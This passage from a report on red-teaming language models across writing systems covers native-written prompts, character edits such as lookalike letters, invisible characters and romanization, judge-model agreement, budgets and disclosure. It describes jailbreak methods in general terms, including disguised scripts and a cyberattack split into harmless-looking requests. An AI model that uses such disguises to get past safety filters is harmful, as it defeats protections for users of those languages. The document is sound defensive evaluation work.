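Native speakers should write the prompts and the character edits specific to their script, and different native speakers should check that the edited text is readable. MLCommons, an industry and research group that publishes AI benchmarks, describes a similar division of work in *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026). The group is building a test whose prompts combine text with images. Regional partners in places such as Singapore, India and South Korea write the prompts, check them with other people from the same culture, and help decide what a good answer would be.

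One of its prompts asks whether a clock is a good retirement gift for a Chinese colleague. In Mandarin, "giving a clock" sounds the same as a phrase about seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer mentions the problem. A translator working from an English list of risks would be unlikely to think of this prompt. Knowing which words sound alike also helps a writer find believable same-sound edits.

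A reasonable minimum for each script is two writers and three readers. The readers mustn't see the original prompts before the legibility check, but can label the model's answers later. The whole team also needs someone who can inspect code points, because spreadsheets and translation tools sometimes strip invisible characters or normalize the text. Written instructions help keep the tests comparable across scripts. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, on an earlier contest, includes one guide for red-teamers and another for annotators.

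A second exercise by the government AI safety institutes, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or file search. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time, the organizers kept the judge models' verdicts separate from the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them. Annotators could also mark a result as impossible to assess, for example after a technical failure.

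One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators, so correcting every language in the same direction would make the Mandarin results less accurate.

When testing character edits on agents, the team should also check that the tools can still find everything the edited request mentions. In the exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool failed. A lookalike letter in a file name could similarly stop the agent from finding the file, and a careless tester would record that the agent had resisted the attack.

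### Testing the whole system

People use a model together with its standing instructions, input cleaning and filters, so the team should test all of them together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, for harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of responses were harmless without standing instructions, compared with 99.53% on the company's claude.ai site. The failure rate fell by a factor of about eleven, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

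Neither test included all of the production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring. A business that builds on the model with its own instructions and filters can't assume its results will match either figure.

Testing the bare model is useful because it shows how much the system depends on its other layers. The team should also record which layer stopped each prompt. If an English-trained filter stops every attack in Latin script and none in Tamil, results for the whole system won't show that the filter is why more attacks succeed in Tamil.

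### Retesting after a fix

A fix for one cell can harm another. For example, text cleaning that works for English can break Persian spelling. After each fix, the team should rerun the failed cell, its matching harmless prompts, and a sample of clean and edited prompts from every other script.

One replay of a successful attack isn't enough to show that a fix worked. IMDA observed that the same prompt could fail once and succeed another time. If an attack works on 20% of attempts, a single replay will fail 80% of the time even without a fix. If the success rate were still 20%, fourteen replays in a row would all fail less than 5% of the time, so fourteen straight failures are decent evidence that the rate has fallen.

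The team should also withhold some successful edits from the developers who fix the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that hadn't produced any training data. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. For each script, the team could similarly give the developers half of the successful edits and keep the other half for the retest.

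### A worked budget

With 353 prompts in each cell, the full grid needs 17,650 edited harmful prompts. The same 353 prompts can serve all five edit families in a script, so the writers only have to write 3,530 harmful prompts and as many harmless twins. Counting the edited and clean versions of both, each configuration of the system has to answer 42,360 prompts.

A judge model can label all the answers, and people can check 10% of them. For the edited harmful prompts, that means 1,765 labels if one person reads each sampled answer. At $0.20 per label, the rate paid for TukaBench, those labels would cost $353. Having three people read each sampled answer would cost $1,059.

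The table assumes pay of $20 an hour, five minutes to write each prompt and two minutes to make each edit by hand. Software applies the other four families of edits. The legibility cost is the earlier estimate of $120 for one kind of edit in one script.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write harmful prompts and harmless twins | 7,060 prompts, 588 hours | $11,800 |
| Make the script's own edits | 7,060 edits, 235 hours | $4,700 |
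| Check legibility | 50 cells | $6,000 |
| Label 10% of answers to edited prompts | 3,530 answers, three people each | $2,100 |
| Total | | $24,600 |

This estimate leaves out management, computing and the engineer's time. It also assumes that the model refuses all 3,530 harmful prompts in clean form, so the team will need to write more than that. Most of the cost is for material the team can reuse, so testing a second model adds only about $2,100 for labels.

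The 10% check gives each script about 176 labelled answers to harmful prompts. If a fifth of the attacks succeed, about 35 of those answers are real successes. The team can then estimate the share of successes the judge catches, to within about 16 percentage points if the true share is around 60%. Each edit family within a script would have only about seven successes, so the team has to combine all five families. This works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on all five.

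### What to cut first

The number of prompts per cell is the best place to save, provided the team follows up on the worst results.

| Cut | Edited harmful prompts left | What the team no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Screen every cell with 90 prompts, then run 353 new ones in the ten worst | 8,030 | Whether cells that looked safe have modest weaknesses |
| Use 90 prompts per cell with no follow-up | 4,500 | Whether differences much smaller than 20 points are real |
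| Drop one edit family | 14,120 | Anything about that family in any script |
| Drop two scripts | 14,120 | Anything about those scripts |
| Halve the human check | 17,650 | The judge's catch rate to within 16 points (the margin becomes 23) |

The follow-up needs new prompts because the ten worst cells will have scored badly partly by chance. Including the screening results would make them look worse than they are.

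A test of 90 prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. If none of the 90 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times.

If that saving isn't enough, the team could use fewer prompts to test edits that input cleaning already removes. A few dozen per script would show whether the cleaning works, though not whether a rarer character gets through. Only after that should the team drop a script, starting with one closely related to another in the grid. For example, Tamil could go before Hangul because Devanagari also uses attached vowel signs, though the team would then have no results for Tamil itself.

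Halving the human check should be the last budget cut, because it saves only about $1,100, or 4% of the total, and makes every corrected success rate less certain.

### Crowds, experts and automated attackers

Crowds are good at finding easy failures across many languages. In Singapore's first contest, over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the incidents took only one prompt. The headline's figure of nearly 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts people made in each language. Contests also reward success, so participants tend to repeat what works and leave other cells of the grid empty.

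Experts are better at attacks that need patience. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside company, sent Claude Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, trying to make it produce working cyberattacks. The company never got a complete attack from that model alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that looked harmless separately, and in four of those sessions they got a working attack with help from a weaker model. But a cybersecurity expert may know nothing about Tamil spelling, so a character-level test also needs experts in the script.

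Automated attacks are easy to repeat. Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the tested model in each session. If a request is blocked, it can return to an earlier point and try something else. Another attacker, from the company Gray Swan, obtained useful information for only two of 200 harmful or borderline queries. OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if the model resists all of a set number of attempts, which is a sensible rule for comparing scripts too.

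None of these examples compares people and software on the same task, so they don't show which finds more weaknesses per dollar. They also don't show whether a model can write good native edits in a script it handles poorly, which nobody seems to have measured directly.

Indirect evidence suggests that models may be poor at writing attacks in some languages. GPT-4.1 was much worse than native speakers at restoring disguised Korean, and a model that can't read disguised text is unlikely to be good at producing it. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model's output was in the right language for only about half of the Telugu tasks.

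A small trial in each script can show whether it is cheaper to get usable edits from a model or from native writers. The team could collect 100 edits from each, mix them, and have readers check them all. Suppose checking an edit costs $0.60, paying a person to write one costs $0.67, and generating one with a model costs almost nothing. If 95% of the human edits pass, each usable one costs about $1.34, so model-written edits are cheaper only if more than 45% of them pass.

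A model can probably already interpret the edits it is able to write, so a test made entirely of them could miss the disguises that work best. It is better for native writers to supply the patterns and for software to apply them to hundreds of prompts.

### What developers and public bodies do now

Current practice covers several languages but rarely varies the script of one language, and character edits are rarer still.

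Anthropic tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which use six scripts, a good range for seven languages. However, the published results combine all seven, which can hide large differences between them. If each language had the same number of prompts, the overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language, or about 37% in one and none in the other six.

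OpenAI groups its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) and gives no breakdown by language or script. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, reports only a 0.1% change from Gemini 2.5 Flash for "Multilingual Safety". It doesn't name the languages or give the starting score, and a change that small is uninformative without that score. The card may also not reflect Google's current tests, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

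MLCommons has the largest prompt sets. Its AILuminate safety test has over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and covers English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese. A separate draft test, in English only, measures how much a model's safety declines under jailbreak attacks. MLCommons is developing Chinese and Hindi attacks for it, which would be a good time to add character edits specific to each script.

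The newer text-and-image test covers more writing systems, with work in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. MLCommons stresses that the prompts aren't simply translations from English. The partners do translate at least some of them from English into a local language, but the plan also includes prompts written in regional languages from the start.

The clearest example of varying the script comes from Kasikornbank, a Thai bank. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the bank put a staff-benefits chatbot through a testing programme run by Singapore. Testers used Thai, romanized Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When one tester asked about the stock market in Thai, the chatbot named specific shares, which someone could take as investment advice. The article doesn't compare the four formats, so it doesn't show whether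 romanization made a difference.

| Test | Languages | Same language in two scripts? | Character edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful requests | Seven, in six scripts | None described | None described |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak set | Not stated | None described | None described |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | Several, not named | None described | None described |
| MLCommons, safety | English, French, some Chinese | None described | None described |
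| MLCommons, jailbreak draft | English | No | None described |
| Singapore's 2026 contest | English and regional languages | None described | None described |
| Kasikornbank | Thai and English | Yes, Thai | None described |

The exercise described by Vij and colleagues included some disguised text, but its ciphers were in English. Developers may run unpublished internal tests, so the table shows only what outsiders can check.

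It is less clear whether the law requires a company to test in every language it serves. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules it follows, and describes its compliance framework as covering systemic risks, but it doesn't link its choice of seven languages to either. To learn its obligations, a company should have a lawyer check both texts and the consumer and discrimination laws of the countries it serves.

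### What to publish and what to report privately

A red team has to give developers enough detail to fix a weakness without giving everyone else a working attack. It can usually publish the writing systems it tested, the types of edits it used, its success rates and its methods. It should send the exact prompts, the positions of successful edits, any substitution lists and the harmful answers privately to the developer.

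The private report should include the attack text as a list of code points. A screenshot doesn't show which lookalike character the tester used, and an email program may remove the invisible character that made the attack work. If the weakness is in a filter or tokenizer that several companies use, its maker needs the report too.

Anthropic rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks on four scales, which also help with character edits:

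- how much the attack adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into real harm
- how easily others could discover it

Romanization would score high on discoverability because millions of people already write that way. It may score low on added capability, since Bin Safi found that most answers that weren't refusals were off topic. Keeping the general idea secret would therefore achieve little. The case for secrecy would be much stronger for a rare sequence of invisible characters that gets models to give detailed harmful answers in many scripts.

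Publishing results by script shows attackers which scripts have weaker protection. It also informs the people who use those scripts, who have little other way to find out. A sensible compromise is to give the developer a fixed period to respond and then publish the results. Software security researchers commonly allow 90 days.

Some prompts should stay private even after a fix. Developers may train on published prompts, and a later model could then pass the test without being safer against new edits. To avoid this, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test.

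### A minimum reporting list

A reader needs the following to judge a test or repeat it:

1. The model version, the test date, and which standing instructions, filters and input cleaning were active.
2. Each language and script, with the number of prompts and whether native speakers wrote or translated them.
3. Each family of edits, who or what made them, and the number of edits in a stated unit.
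4. The share of edited words that native readers recovered.
5. What counted as a successful attack, and how many attempts each prompt received.
6. Clean and edited results for harmful prompts and harmless twins, separated into fulfilled, refused and misunderstood.
7. Results for each script, with margins of error, before any overall average.
8. The judge model, the number of human labels, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each script.
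9. The cells that the team left empty, and why.
10. What the team withheld, and which developers received it.
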